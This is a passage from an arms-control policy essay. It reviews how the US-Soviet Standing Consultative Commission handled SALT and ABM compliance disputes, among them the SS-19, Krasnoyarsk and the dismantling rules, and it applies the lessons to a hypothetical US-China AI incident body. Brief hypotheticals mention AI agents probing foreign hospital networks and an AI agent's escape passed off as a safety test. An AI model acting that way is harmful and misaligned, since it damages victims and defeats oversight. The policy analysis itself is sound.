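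The United States closed the question in early 1977, after it concluded from further intelligence that the silos were serving as control posts. The State Department's account doesn't say whether the Soviets met either American request, and the Heritage Foundation complained that the account omitted what had happened to the old control posts. If the Soviets kept those, they could in theory have used the new silos for something else.

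Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of SALT, wanted proof that the Soviets would never put missiles in the silos, and Colby admitted to the National Security Council that he could not provide it. No Soviet answer in the commission could have proved it either. The United States accepted an explanation of how the Soviets were using the silos and kept monitoring the sites. That was reasonable if analysts could detect a conversion within six months. Ford asked whether they could, but the published minutes omit the reply.

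### The late dismantling of old launchers

For each submarine launcher the Soviets added above 740, they had to dismantle an older launcher within four months of the start of the new submarine's sea trials. By early 1976 they had 51 launchers to dismantle, and they missed the deadline on 41 of them.

The United States decided to raise this, but the Soviets admitted it first. They blamed technical problems, promised to finish by 1 June 1976, and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until then. The State Department says they kept both promises.

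Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this was the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and that it was a violation of the commission's procedures. McCrory, the CIA official, distinguished violating the procedures from violating the Interim Agreement itself, because he had no evidence that the Soviets ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. Senator Muskie asked whether breaking procedures that defined the agreement's requirements wasn't at least a technical breach of the agreement. McCrory replied that he was not a lawyer. Muskie's reading seems more natural, although the breach mattered little militarily if the launchers in question could no longer fire.

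The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson gave a harsher account in September 1979. He wrote that the Soviets had lied in June 1976 about having finished, and that they did not dismantle the launchers until October. Graybeal disputed Anderson's claim that the Soviets had exceeded their limits, and said they had met the four-month deadline ever since the one lapse. But according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*, in autumn 1976 the Soviets should have fully dismantled 67 launchers and had finished or almost finished only 59. They should also have begun work on 56 more by late October, but analysts had found activity at only 49. Analysts may have missed some of the work, but these figures make it hard to believe that the Soviets were fully back on schedule.

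The Soviet admission of delay was unusual, and the reporting rules probably encouraged it. Each side had to report on its dismantling on the first day of every session, so the Soviets could either admit the delay or submit a false report that American satellites might expose. Howard Stoertz of the CIA thought the admission had been difficult for the Soviets and must have needed approval from their highest leaders.

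### The American shelters

American crews had used shelters over Minuteman silos since 1962, first for construction and then for modernisation. The early ones covered 300 or 700 square feet. The 1973 model was almost four times the size of the larger early model, and between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets complained that the shelters were deliberate concealment. The United States replied that they only kept out bad weather.

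At the special session, according to Kissinger, the American delegation offered to modify the shelters as part of arrangements to remove other compliance ambiguities. This came close to trading one compliance question for another, which Graybeal later advised against. In early 1977, after the two sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, the United States cut their size by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still impeded verification. The United States said it had always complied and saw no need to do more.

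In November 1978 the Soviets took the complaint to the SALT II talks. They argued that the shelters made it harder to distinguish silos for Minuteman II, which carried one warhead, from silos for Minuteman III, which carried several. After more than four years of dispute between the two governments, the United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II prohibited any silo shelter that impeded verification.

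The United States denied a breach and then stopped the activity, much as the Soviets did with the SA-5 radar. A critic who treats the Soviet decision to stop as evidence of guilt should treat the American one the same way. But a government may also stop because it decides that an activity is not worth the suspicion it causes.

### The SS-19 and unilateral statements

The ban on converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones did not define a heavy missile. The American negotiators mainly wanted to stop the Soviets from putting the very large SS-9 into silos built for the smaller SS-11. They also proposed limiting the volume of light missiles, but the Soviets refused. On 26 May 1972, the last day of the talks, the American delegation therefore declared that it would regard any missile "significantly" larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviets rejected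 this, and Kissinger noted that the United States never told them what "significantly" meant.

According to the Heritage Foundation, the SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, about 45 per cent more than the SS-11's 69. Graybeal believed the Soviets had refused the definition because they already knew how big their new missile would be.

The agreed limit on silos was not much help. A silo is roughly a cylinder, with volume

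*V* = π*d*²*h* / 4

where *d* is its diameter and *h* its depth. If the depth grows by 15 per cent, the volume grows by 15 per cent. If the diameter grows by 15 per cent instead, the volume grows by 32 per cent, and if both do, by 52 per cent. The two governments had not settled which of these they meant. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress that the limit allowed an increase of 15 per cent in one dimension, or perhaps a combination of smaller increases in both. Laird, when he was defense secretary, wrote to Jackson that the volume of the missiles could grow by about 30 per cent. Neither answer bound the Soviets. In any case, they fitted the SS-19 mainly by making better use of the space in their silos, although they dug some of them deeper.

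In March 1975 Kissinger told the National Security Council that what the Soviets were doing was legal. The United States was planning a larger missile, the MX, which could fit into American silos in the same way. Schlesinger saw the irony that the United States would be violating its own unilateral statement, which did not bind the Soviets because they had never accepted it. He said that unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else".

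The commission made little progress on the question. The American side said the missile was inconsistent with its statement, and the Soviets said the silo limits were enough. The two governments then moved the matter to the SALT II talks, because Graybeal thought a side negotiating the same issue in two places was likely to "buy the same horse twice". SALT II separated light missiles from heavy ones by launch weight and throw-weight (roughly, the weight a missile can send towards its targets). It set the SS-19 as the upper limit for light missiles, so the Soviets kept the missile that the American statement was meant to exclude.

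The statement did more harm in Washington than in Moscow. Some officials had given Congress the impression that it would control the size of Soviet missiles. Someone in Congress later told Graybeal that if the SS-19 was not a technical violation, it certainly violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". American legislators had come to judge Soviet compliance partly by a reading that the Soviets had rejected.

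Unilateral statements complicated two other American questions. The statement on radar tests contained an exemption that the Soviets could cite in their defence. The other question concerned Kamchatka. Shortly before signing the ABM Treaty, the American delegation gave the Soviets a list of both countries' ABM test ranges that left out Kamchatka, and the Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected it. When a new radar appeared there in 1975, they said Kamchatka had already been a test range in 1972, and an older radar at the site supported this claim. Graybeal warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee not to mistake silence for agreement, because a side that stays silent remains free to act as it likes later.

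These statements can still be useful. In 1972 the United States declared that deploying mobile ICBMs would be inconsistent with the aims of the Interim Agreement. The Soviets tested one, the SS-16, but the State Department did not believe they had deployed it. Graybeal thought the American statement might or might not have influenced them. Senator Jacob Javits suggested that a government could more safely use such statements to announce what it intends to do itself. If the United States said openly that it would keep sharing nuclear information with its allies and the Soviets ratified SALT II anyway, they would find it hard to object later. Graybeal agreed that this gave a government a good defence.

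### How much the commission resolved

In a written answer to the Senate committee, Buchheim said that in every case the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or new information had removed American concerns. This is not true of the SS-19. The Soviets kept deploying it, and new information only confirmed that it was large. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times opinion article by a former Arms Control and Disarmament Agency employee, says the commission satisfactorily resolved all eight American questions and all six Soviet ones. The dispute over privacy disproves that.

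The two sides at least stopped arguing over eleven of the thirteen questions, but the commission does not deserve all the credit. The SALT II negotiators settled the questions about the SS-19 and the Atlas and Titan launchers, ended the dispute over the shelters, and were the first to discuss the net at the test range. When the existing text did not answer a question, the commission could hand it to these negotiators because they were already writing a new text. The commission would have had much more trouble with the SS-19 without the SALT II talks.

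It is hard to know how often a complaint caused an activity to end. Something stopped or changed in four cases, but the government responsible explained why in only one, that of the American shelters, where the United States said it was responding to Soviet concerns. The timing suggests that complaints also mattered in the SA-5 case and in the broader dispute over concealment. In March 1975, weeks after the special session, Kissinger reported that the Soviets might already have reduced their concealment. But they had also denied that the agreement covered some of it, and some may have ended because it was no longer needed. The Heritage Foundation suspected that the Soviets removed the net over a test site in 1977 because they had obtained the test information they needed.

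The Heritage Foundation also noted that the State Department's report on concealment was carefully worded. It said there was no longer "an expanding pattern", which leaves open the possibility that the Soviets kept concealing things at the existing level. The United States had complained about canvas over launch pads, sheds over railway lines at a missile factory, hidden submarine hulls and dummy submarines. At one meeting, Colby showed Ford a photograph of a bent rubber dummy. Nobody there was sure what the dummies were for, and Kissinger did not know what rule they broke.

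Other critics went further. Laird wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviets had repeatedly and flagrantly violated the treaties, though Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, according to the Los Angeles Times, called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". By then an advisory panel had accused the Soviets of "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements they had joined, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. The panel's findings are weak evidence about the commission's work in the 1970s, because many of the agreements were outside the commission's mandate and the most serious allegation concerned the Krasnoyarsk radar, which came after the cases discussed here.

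The Heritage Foundation's 1978 paper is more useful because it deals with individual cases. Its main complaint was that the Soviets exploited vague wording and that the settlements let them keep what they had gained, such as radar data and a larger missile. It did not claim to have proved a string of violations. The complaint is largely right about the SS-19 and may be right about the SA-5. It is less persuasive about the silos, which did turn out to be control posts. The late dismantling may have gained the Soviets some time, but nothing in the record suggests that it gained them usable launchers.

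Almost all of this evidence comes from American officials, who had reasons to present the record favourably. In 1979 the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. In 1975 Kissinger drafted remarks in which Ford would tell officials not to give Jackson a "lever" against the next agreement. But the secret records broadly match the public ones. Kissinger told Ford in a paper that there was no evidence of Soviet violations, and Schlesinger, who had little need to reassure anyone at the meeting, agreed that the SS-19 did not violate the treaty. The Soviet side is harder to judge, because these sources contain its replies only in American summaries. Everard describes studying the commission as reconstructing a centre from its margins, because so much official documentation is missing.

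The commission also worked in favourable conditions. *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that it could succeed only when the leaders of both countries wanted a solution. In the 1970s both governments were trying to conclude SALT II and had good reason to keep small disputes from spoiling it. The record supports the view that two rivals who wanted their agreements to last could use private questions to clear up misunderstandings and get some troubling activities stopped, but it does not show that the commission could make an unwilling government comply.

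### What an AI body could expect

If the United States and China agreed to report AI incidents to each other, most questions about those incidents would probably end with an explanation or stay open. An incident would usually be over by the time one government asked about it, so there would be nothing to stop. The other government might say that it had not known about the incident, that the system belonged to criminals, or that the damage was too small to report.

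Such explanations would be harder to check than Soviet ones. American analysts could watch the III-X silos for years until they could tell from the equipment what the silos were for. If Beijing said it learned of an incident only on Tuesday, Washington could not use photographs to check when an official opened the company's report, but it could ask for the report's date and compare it with the victim's records. If nothing confirmed the explanation, the two sides should record the question as open, so that nobody could later claim they had resolved it.

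Some activities would last long enough to be stopped. If AI agents in one country kept probing hospital networks in the other, the hospitals would notice when the probing ended. But the problem with the SA-5 tests would be worse here, because an agent can copy a hospital's records in minutes, and ending the intrusion does not bring them back. If the body handled such cases at two regular sessions a year, the data would usually have been copied before it met.

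**Late warnings** are the closest equivalent to late dismantling, and a government might well admit to giving one. Under SALT, the Soviets faced a clear deadline, a regular duty to report and a rival that could check the result. An AI agreement could easily include the first two. Checking would depend on victims, so a government would have more reason to admit a late warning about an incident in the other country than about one confined to a company's laboratory.

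Disputes over conduct that the text does not forbid would be common at first, because the list of reportable incidents could not anticipate every new kind of system. They could still be settled if the AI dialogue is meeting and can amend the list, much as SALT II addressed missile size. If the dialogue has lapsed, the body will have nowhere to refer these disputes.

The SS-19 dispute shows why each government should be careful how it describes the agreement at home. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, which China has not publicly accepted, already resembles the American statement on heavy missiles. If American officials told Congress that China had promised to keep humans involved in every military decision, and China then deployed an automatic defence against drones, many in Congress would call this cheating. Beijing could reply that it had agreed only that AI should remain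 under human control.

Exemptions need the same care. If Washington declared on its own that incidents during safety tests did not require a warning, Beijing could describe almost any escape by an AI agent as part of a safety test, and Washington would find it hard to object. It would be safer for Washington to announce which incidents it would itself report and invite Beijing to do the same. If Beijing refuses a definition, American officials should tell Congress that the two sides have not agreed on one, so that Congress can judge the agreement with that in mind.

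## Turning settlements into procedures and definitions

Most of the commission's work was writing rules, and few people outside the two governments heard about it. The SALT I agreements required the two countries to dismantle certain weapons but did not define dismantling. Moscow could have called a silo dismantled after removing the missile and locking the door, while Washington would have seen a silo that could be reloaded. The commissioners had to settle such points before either side could fairly accuse the other of failing to comply.

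### The dismantling rules of 1974

On 3 July 1974 Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed two protocols that the commission had prepared, one for offensive weapons and one for missile defences. Each initialled text in the CIA's records contains guidelines describing the result of dismantling and attached procedures listing the physical steps. Under the guidelines, a dismantled launcher would be unusable, satellites could detect any attempt to reactivate it, and reactivating it would take nearly as long as building a new one.

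For a missile silo, the owner first had to remove the missiles, warheads and launch equipment. It then had to dismantle or destroy the doors and their rails, the launch tube, the exhaust ducts and the headworks at the top of the shaft. After that it had to leave the shaft open for six months before filling it with earth.

| Item | What the owner had to do | Time limit | What stayed visible |
|---|---|---|---|
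| ICBM silo | Remove missiles and equipment; dismantle or destroy the doors, launch tube and headworks | Four months from the start of the new submarine's sea trials | Open shaft for six months |
| Above-ground ICBM launcher | Make the control bunker and a circle of the pad at least 20 metres wide unusable; remove the fuel tanks | Four months from the start of the sea trials | Site free of earth cover for six months |
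| Missile submarine | Scrap it, cut out its missile section or, on some older types, remove the launch tubes with the hull above them | Six months from the start of the sea trials | Work in the open, with launch-tube hatches open |
| Surplus ABM test launcher | Dismantle or destroy the launcher's mount, or the top of its silo | Three months from the start of the work | Site free of earth cover for six months |
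| Unfinished radar buildings at Malmstrom | Cut off the metal reinforcing rods | Start within six months of the agreement | Walls uncovered for six months |

Sea trials began on the day a submarine first sailed under its own power from the harbour where it was built or fitted out. A satellite has a fair chance of detecting that, and much less chance of detecting the day an admiral declares a submarine ready. If a new Soviet submarine began sea trials on 1 March, the Soviets had to begin dismantling the older silos by that date and finish by 1 July. If they finished on 1 July, the shafts had to stay open until 1 January. American satellites therefore had six months to photograph the shafts, and analysts could compare their count with the figures the Soviets reported at the next regular session.

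Analysts also knew where to look, because the rules allowed each country to dismantle submarines only at shipyards on specified coasts. Even the coasts needed defining, and Graybeal put on record that the American Atlantic coast included the Gulf of Mexico. But one important rule stayed loose. A country could not have more replacement submarines under construction at once than a "normal construction schedule" allowed, and the text defined that schedule only by the country's own past or present practice.

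Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States got about 80 per cent of what it had first asked for in the procedures for offensive weapons. It could ask for a lot because the Soviets were doing the dismantling. But because the procedures were so detailed, American analysts kept finding small departures from them after the late dismantling of 1976, at sites that could no longer launch anything. Graybeal thought checking every detail of an almost completely dismantled site wasted intelligence resources.

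### Moving a defence site and speeding up a warning

A 1974 protocol limited the United States and the Soviet Union to one missile-defence area each and let each country switch once to the other permitted kind of area. The United States could switch from defending a missile field to defending Washington, and the Soviet Union could switch from defending Moscow to defending a missile field. The protocol, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, left the procedures for the switch to the commission.

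The danger was that a country would build the new site first, be slow to remove the old one, and have two for a while. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction*, signed in October 1976, therefore required the country to coordinate construction and removal and report on both twice a year. A companion text, the Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Section III, Paragraph 5 of the Procedures*, gave the country a year from the start of dismantling to finish taking down a replaced radar. That limit covered the radars then in service, and the text treated later types separately. Neither country ever used the rules for an exchange.

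The commission also worked on the 1971 agreement about accidental nuclear war. The United States suggested a protocol to make the immediate warnings under that agreement easier and faster to send, and the two sides negotiated it in 1975 and 1976. It entered into force on 30 March 1977 according to Buchheim's statement to the senators, or in September 1976 according to the short history printed with the hearing. Although the two governments already had a duty to warn and a line to use, they spent more than a year agreeing on how to send the message. A US–China incident channel will probably need similar work.

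### What counted as a test "in an ABM mode"

The ABM Treaty used the phrase "in an ABM mode" both to help define which missiles, launchers and radars were parts of a missile defence and to prohibit the parties from testing any others in that way. But the treaty did not explain the phrase. The United States offered its own reading in 1972, and the Soviets later used an exemption in that reading to justify their use of the SA-5 radar.

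The two sides finally agreed on a meaning on 1 November 1978, in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*. It defines a test by what the equipment does:

- An interceptor missile counts as tested if an ABM radar guides it to intercept a strategic missile, even if it misses. It also counts if it leaves an ABM launcher under the guidance of an ABM radar.
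- A launcher counts if it has launched an ABM interceptor.
- A radar counts if it tracks and guides an interceptor. It also counts if it tracks a strategic missile while working together with an ABM radar that is guiding an interceptor.

A target missile could count as a strategic one if the relevant part of its flight was similar. Radars were exempt if they were for early warning, tracking objects in space, or verification, or if a country built and used them only as instruments for weapons tests. A radar in ordinary use was also exempt if a missile happened to pass through its field of view. Schlesinger had suggested this innocent explanation for the SA-5 in 1975.

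Under these criteria, the Soviets could still have argued that an SA-5 radar following a missile on its own had not been tested in an ABM mode. The agreed statement dealt with this in a separate rule, which barred the parties from measuring strategic missiles with air-defence radars used as instruments at test ranges. This rule closed most of the gap that the American exemption had left. It was also easier to apply, because nobody had to establish whether the Soviets were recording a test flight or improving an air-defence system.

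The same document settled the question about Kamchatka. It named two existing test ranges for each country, including Kamchatka, and required notice of any new range within 30 days of the start of certain construction work.

Commissioners Buchheim and Ustinov also promised, in identical words, that doubts about individual radars would come back to the commission (*Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*; *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*). This was a sensible improvement on the unilateral statements of 1972.

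Some questions stayed open. If either country developed interceptors that did not need an ABM radar to guide them, the commission would have to discuss the definition again. The two countries also had no agreed way to tell an ABM radar from an early-warning radar by its appearance. American instructions from the later 1980s, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, stated that comparing physical features seen by satellite would give "only ambiguous conclusions". The United States wanted to judge a radar by its role alongside other systems, which is probably sounder technically but leaves more room for dispute.

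Another difficulty arose where air-defence and missile-defence equipment shared a test range. The 1978 text called for the parties not to test both at the same time, but it allowed air-defence radars to protect the range from aircraft at any time. An observer who detected such a radar during a missile-defence test could not easily tell whether it was guarding the range or taking part in the test.

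The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding Related to Paragraph 2 of Section III*, of 6 June 1985, addressed the operation of air-defence radars during missile-defence tests. The two sides signed a second understanding, on the 1971 agreement, at the same session, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*. The shift from testing to operation made sense because it is easier to detect that a radar is on than to learn why.

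A new definition could not settle a dispute that the old one's vague wording had already caused. In *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, Senator Symms, a committed critic of Soviet compliance, complained that the US government rated Soviet testing of the two kinds of equipment together as only a "highly probable" violation, and demanded that it drop the qualification.

### Precise limits and general wording

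Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he was glad the negotiators had not put numbers on "tested in an ABM mode". He argued that a precise limit encourages the other side to design around it. If the treaty had banned air-defence radars from tracking missiles below an altitude of 40 kilometres, the Soviets could have tracked them down to 41, learned nearly as much, and still complied. General wording would let the United States challenge the whole activity. It also protected secrets, since a precise rule on encrypting missile test signals would have shown the Soviets which signals mattered.

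Graybeal also told the senators that clear, agreed definitions of what an agreement limits were essential to its survival. He seems to have thought that the parties should define the weapons being limited exactly, but sometimes describe forbidden conduct in general terms.

General wording makes it easier for one side to challenge the other's conduct, but it also gives the other side more ways to defend that conduct. The commission had no judge to decide what a general phrase meant in a particular case, so an American challenge could go on for years without a result. Graybeal predicted in 1979 that general wording would put the United States in a better position to challenge the encryption of test signals, but the dispute was still on the commission's agenda in 1985.

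General wording can also let a government depart from its own past position. In late 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broad reading of the ABM Treaty that allowed more testing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, its missile-defence research programme. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the broad reading, objected that the narrow one still prevented realistic tests of systems not fixed on land. Supporters of both readings claimed to be faithful to the treaty, though the readings had very different consequences for the programme.

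The SS-19 dispute supports both arguments. The word "heavy" was too vague to stop the missile, and the Soviets designed around the more exact limit on silos.

The 1974 protocols suggest a solution. Their guidelines state the purpose in general terms, and their procedures give exact steps that the commission could amend. If one side found a way to follow every step but leave a launcher easy to reactivate, the other could appeal to the guidelines and propose a new step. This works best when both governments accept the purpose. It would not have helped with the SS-19, because the Soviets never agreed to keep their light missiles small.

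### Three AI terms

A duty to report incidents would work better if it followed the 1978 definition and listed events, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer in the other country. A general clause could cover other events of similar gravity, which the commissioners would discuss as ambiguous situations. A duty to report every "serious incident" would be too vague by itself, since a government could always say that an embarrassing incident was not serious. A damage threshold, say $10 million, would be clearer but easy to avoid. A company could leave lost business out of its estimate, and an AI agent that quietly copied a hospital's records might cause no measurable loss for months.

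The 1978 ban on simultaneous tests is also worth copying. It prevented some arguments about what a radar was doing by keeping it out of situations where the question would arise. Governments could require developers to run their most dangerous hacking tests of AI agents on computers with no internet connection. If an agent then turned up on a foreign network, the developer's government could not excuse it as part of a permitted test. Some tests may need a live connection, so the body would have to allow exceptions, perhaps with advance notice.

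**Human involvement** is harder to define. The agreement would do better to specify which decisions it covers, what an officer must know, and whether the officer can refuse an AI system's recommendation than to set a minimum time for considering it. A 30-second minimum would be precise but nearly worthless, because an officer could wait 30 seconds and then approve every recommendation. The agreement should also name its exemptions, such as automatic defences against incoming missiles, much as the 1978 text exempted early-warning radars. Even with a good definition, each government would have little evidence of what happens inside the other's command posts. The definition's main use might be to make each side work out its own rules.

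Governments that agree on the phrase **frontier model** may still disagree about its purpose. It can mean the most capable models of the day, or any model capable enough to be dangerous. The two meanings cover the same models when the first dangerous one appears, but they diverge as cheaper models catch up with it. A government that wants to watch only the leading companies will raise its threshold over time, while one worried about a particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, will have to lower it.

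### A computing threshold that ages

Suppose the two governments want to cover any model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) to train today. They write a rule requiring safety tests for every training run above 10²⁶ operations. The number is clear, and we can leave aside the difficulty of detecting a large training run here.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the computing needed for the original capability after *t* years is

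*C*(*t*) = 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a ninth as many in two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A developer could then train an equally capable model, and the rule would not apply to it.

Threefold is close to the central estimate of Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), who found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At the fast end of their range it halved every five months, which is about 5.3-fold a year. The rule then fails much sooner:

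| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ |

These estimates concern how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous skills may fall at a different rate. Developers could also get around the threshold without any general improvement in efficiency. They might train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, or split the work into several runs and claim that each was separate. The rule would need to define a training run as carefully as the 1974 procedures defined the start of sea trials.

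A standing body could revise the threshold at its regular sessions. With two sessions a year and threefold annual progress, it would divide the threshold by the square root of three each time, lowering it to 5.8 × 10²⁵ at the first session and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the fourth. The commission worked far more slowly. It took more than three and a half years to get from the first American question about the SA-5 to the 1978 definition. Over that time, threefold annual progress would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 60.

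The speed of revision would depend partly on who had to consent. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Supplementary Protocol to the Protocol on Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction* (1976) took effect when the two commissioners signed it and let the commission amend its procedures. The governments still controlled the result through their instructions. Graybeal explained that the 1974 procedures were legally binding but did not go to the Senate for approval because they created no new obligation "in terms of limits". The administration sent them to congressional committees for information.

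A lower computing threshold would be difficult to defend on that basis, because it would bring new companies and models under the rule and so looks more like a new limit than a new procedure. The 1997 agreements on the line between strategic and shorter-range missile defences suggest that such a change could need approval outside the commission. The commissioners took part in the signing, but according to documents collected by the Acronym Institute, the agreements were subject to ratification or approval. They also settled which former Soviet states would inherit the ABM Treaty, so they did much more than adjust a number.

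The two governments could get most of the consent in advance. The original agreement could state the capability it is meant to cover, set the threshold at 10²⁶, and authorise the commissioners to lower it as far as 10²⁵ on instructions from their governments. Lowering it further would require an amendment, with whatever approval each country's law required. Threefold annual progress would use up that range in about two years and one month, so legislators would have to reconsider the threshold fairly soon. Each country would also need a domestic law that let a regulator apply the new number to companies, because without one in the United States, American developers would not have to obey a threshold the commissioners had agreed on.

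They would still have to decide what happens if the commissioners disagree. If the old threshold stays in force, the government that prefers a weaker rule only has to refuse every change and wait. The agreement could instead lower the threshold automatically on a fixed schedule unless both commissioners agreed to stop it. If the schedule assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate were 5.3-fold, the threshold after two years would still be about three times too high, compared with 28 times too high with no revision at all.

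## When a question cannot be settled

Nobody could outvote or overrule a commissioner, so a question the two sides could not settle stayed on the agenda. The worst case was the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviets were building in central Siberia. The United States raised it in the commission in 1983. The Soviets denied any breach for six years, and when they did admit to one, they did so outside the commission.

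According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most American complaints from the treaty's first fifteen years fell in "gray" areas, where the two sides could clarify the wording with an agreed statement. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was harder to settle because the rule was fairly clear and the Soviets were giving a false account of the radar's purpose.

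### A radar in the wrong place

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty barred both countries from deploying new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The negotiators worried most about large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. These take longer to build than the other parts of a missile defence, so a country that already had them in its interior could build a nationwide defence much faster.

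Agreed Statement F, attached to the treaty, restricted large phased-array radars to five uses. A country could build one in a permitted missile-defence area, at a test range, or on its border for early warning. It could also build one anywhere to track objects in space or to verify arms agreements. The last two permissions depended on the radar's purpose, which a satellite photograph does not show, and the text gave no technical test for determining it.

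American intelligence detected the new radar in July 1983. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to instructions for American delegates published by the Office of the Historian. It filled a major gap in Soviet early-warning coverage.

The Soviets had considered a legal site. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the analyst Michael Krepon summarises the account of two former Soviet officials, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have complied with the treaty, but the weather there was harsh and there was no infrastructure. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister (not the commissioner of the same surname), and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site, with space tracking as the cover story.

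American officials suspected a worse purpose, that the radar would help guide interceptors in a nationwide defence. A secret American report calculated that a radar on the northeastern border would have given six more minutes' warning of an attack, and cited this as evidence that the radar was not meant for early warning. But the Soviet government might have accepted a shorter warning to save money. The two former officials had some reason to prefer an innocent motive, but their explanation is still the more plausible one, though it does not make the radar legal.

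### Six years of denial

The secret report leaked, so there is a fairly full account of the first exchange. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, reports that General Richard Ellis, then the US commissioner, told his counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty. Starodubov called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track crewed Soviet spacecraft and help check that both sides met their obligations in space. These were the two uses that the treaty allowed anywhere.

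Ellis replied that the radar could not observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing, and that it looked like other radars the Soviets had identified as early-warning radars. The later American instructions add that its antenna pointed at the horizon, where missiles first appear, rather than higher in the sky. It might have tracked some satellites occasionally, but other Soviet radars were better at it.

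Ellis also asked the Soviets to stop construction until the two sides had resolved the dispute, and Starodubov refused. By the spring of 1985 the Soviets were also arguing that nobody could judge the radar before it began to work, according to the CIA's decision paper for that autumn's session. On that view, a country could finish an illegal radar before anyone was entitled to object, even though such radars were restricted because they took so long to build.

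By then the American side had also given up trying to persuade the Soviets. The agencies agreed that in the autumn Ellis should avoid discussing the space-tracking claim in detail, and should not renew an earlier offer to have experts discuss the radar's use for crewed spaceflight. They may well have been right that the Soviets had nothing new to say. But without technical discussion, the commissioners could do little except exchange accusations and denials.

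Some Soviet officials knew the Americans were right. Katayev (1986), who worked on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, conceded in an internal note that December that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward.

In 1987 the Soviets let members of the US Congress tour the Krasnoyarsk radar site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything. It could not settle the legal question, since American satellites had already shown where the radar was and which way it faced. That December, American officials visited an electronics plant near Gomel, where the Soviets had moved parts of two missile-defence radars, but this visit could not settle the legal question either. The equipment was not working, but the commission's 1978 agreed statement ruled out deploying radars of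 that type there for any purpose, so the United States still called it a violation.

Construction at Krasnoyarsk stopped in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* gives October 1988, but that must be wrong, because the paper's *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov was already describing the halt as a goodwill gesture in July 1988.

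### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviets answered the charge by complaining about two American early-warning radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Both sites already had radars when the treaty came into force. In the 1980s the United States replaced the one at Thule with a large phased-array radar and planned to do the same at Fylingdales. In an internal paper of November 1987, six senior Soviet officials argued that Article VI forbade such radars outside national territory (National Security Archive, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*).

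The United States replied that Article VI(b) covered only radars deployed "in the future", and that the treaty did not limit modernisation of existing radars. On this reading, the treaty protected the early-warning role of the two sites as well as the equipment there in 1972. American officials also pointed out that the Soviets claimed the right to replace their own old radars with phased arrays.

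The American reading is plausible, but the treaty does not specify whether a much more capable radar on an old site is a replacement or a new deployment. Krasnoyarsk was different because there was no old radar to modernise. Both governments wanted to put phased arrays on existing sites, so they could probably have written a rule on replacements in the commission. Instead, the Soviets proposed that both sides mothball the disputed radars, and the Americans refused to bargain over installations they considered legal. Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze was still complaining about Thule and Fylingdales in October 1989, after his government had promised to demolish Krasnoyarsk. This suggests that the complaint was more than a bargaining device.

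### From offers to demolition

In July 1988 Reagan's advisers were split over whether to declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a "material breach", according to Powell in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. Such a breach is serious enough to let the other party suspend or end a treaty. The two governments were due to review the ABM Treaty in Geneva that August, as they did every five years. The American delegates had orders to ask the Soviets to demolish the radar's two main buildings and blow up their foundations.

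William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, led the delegation and met Karpov privately over several lunches. Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* follows these talks almost day by day. Together with earlier and later proposals, they show how slowly the Soviets approached the American demand:

| Date | Soviet proposal | American response |
|---|---|---|
| By November 1987 | Mothball Krasnoyarsk, Thule and Fylingdales together | Refused |
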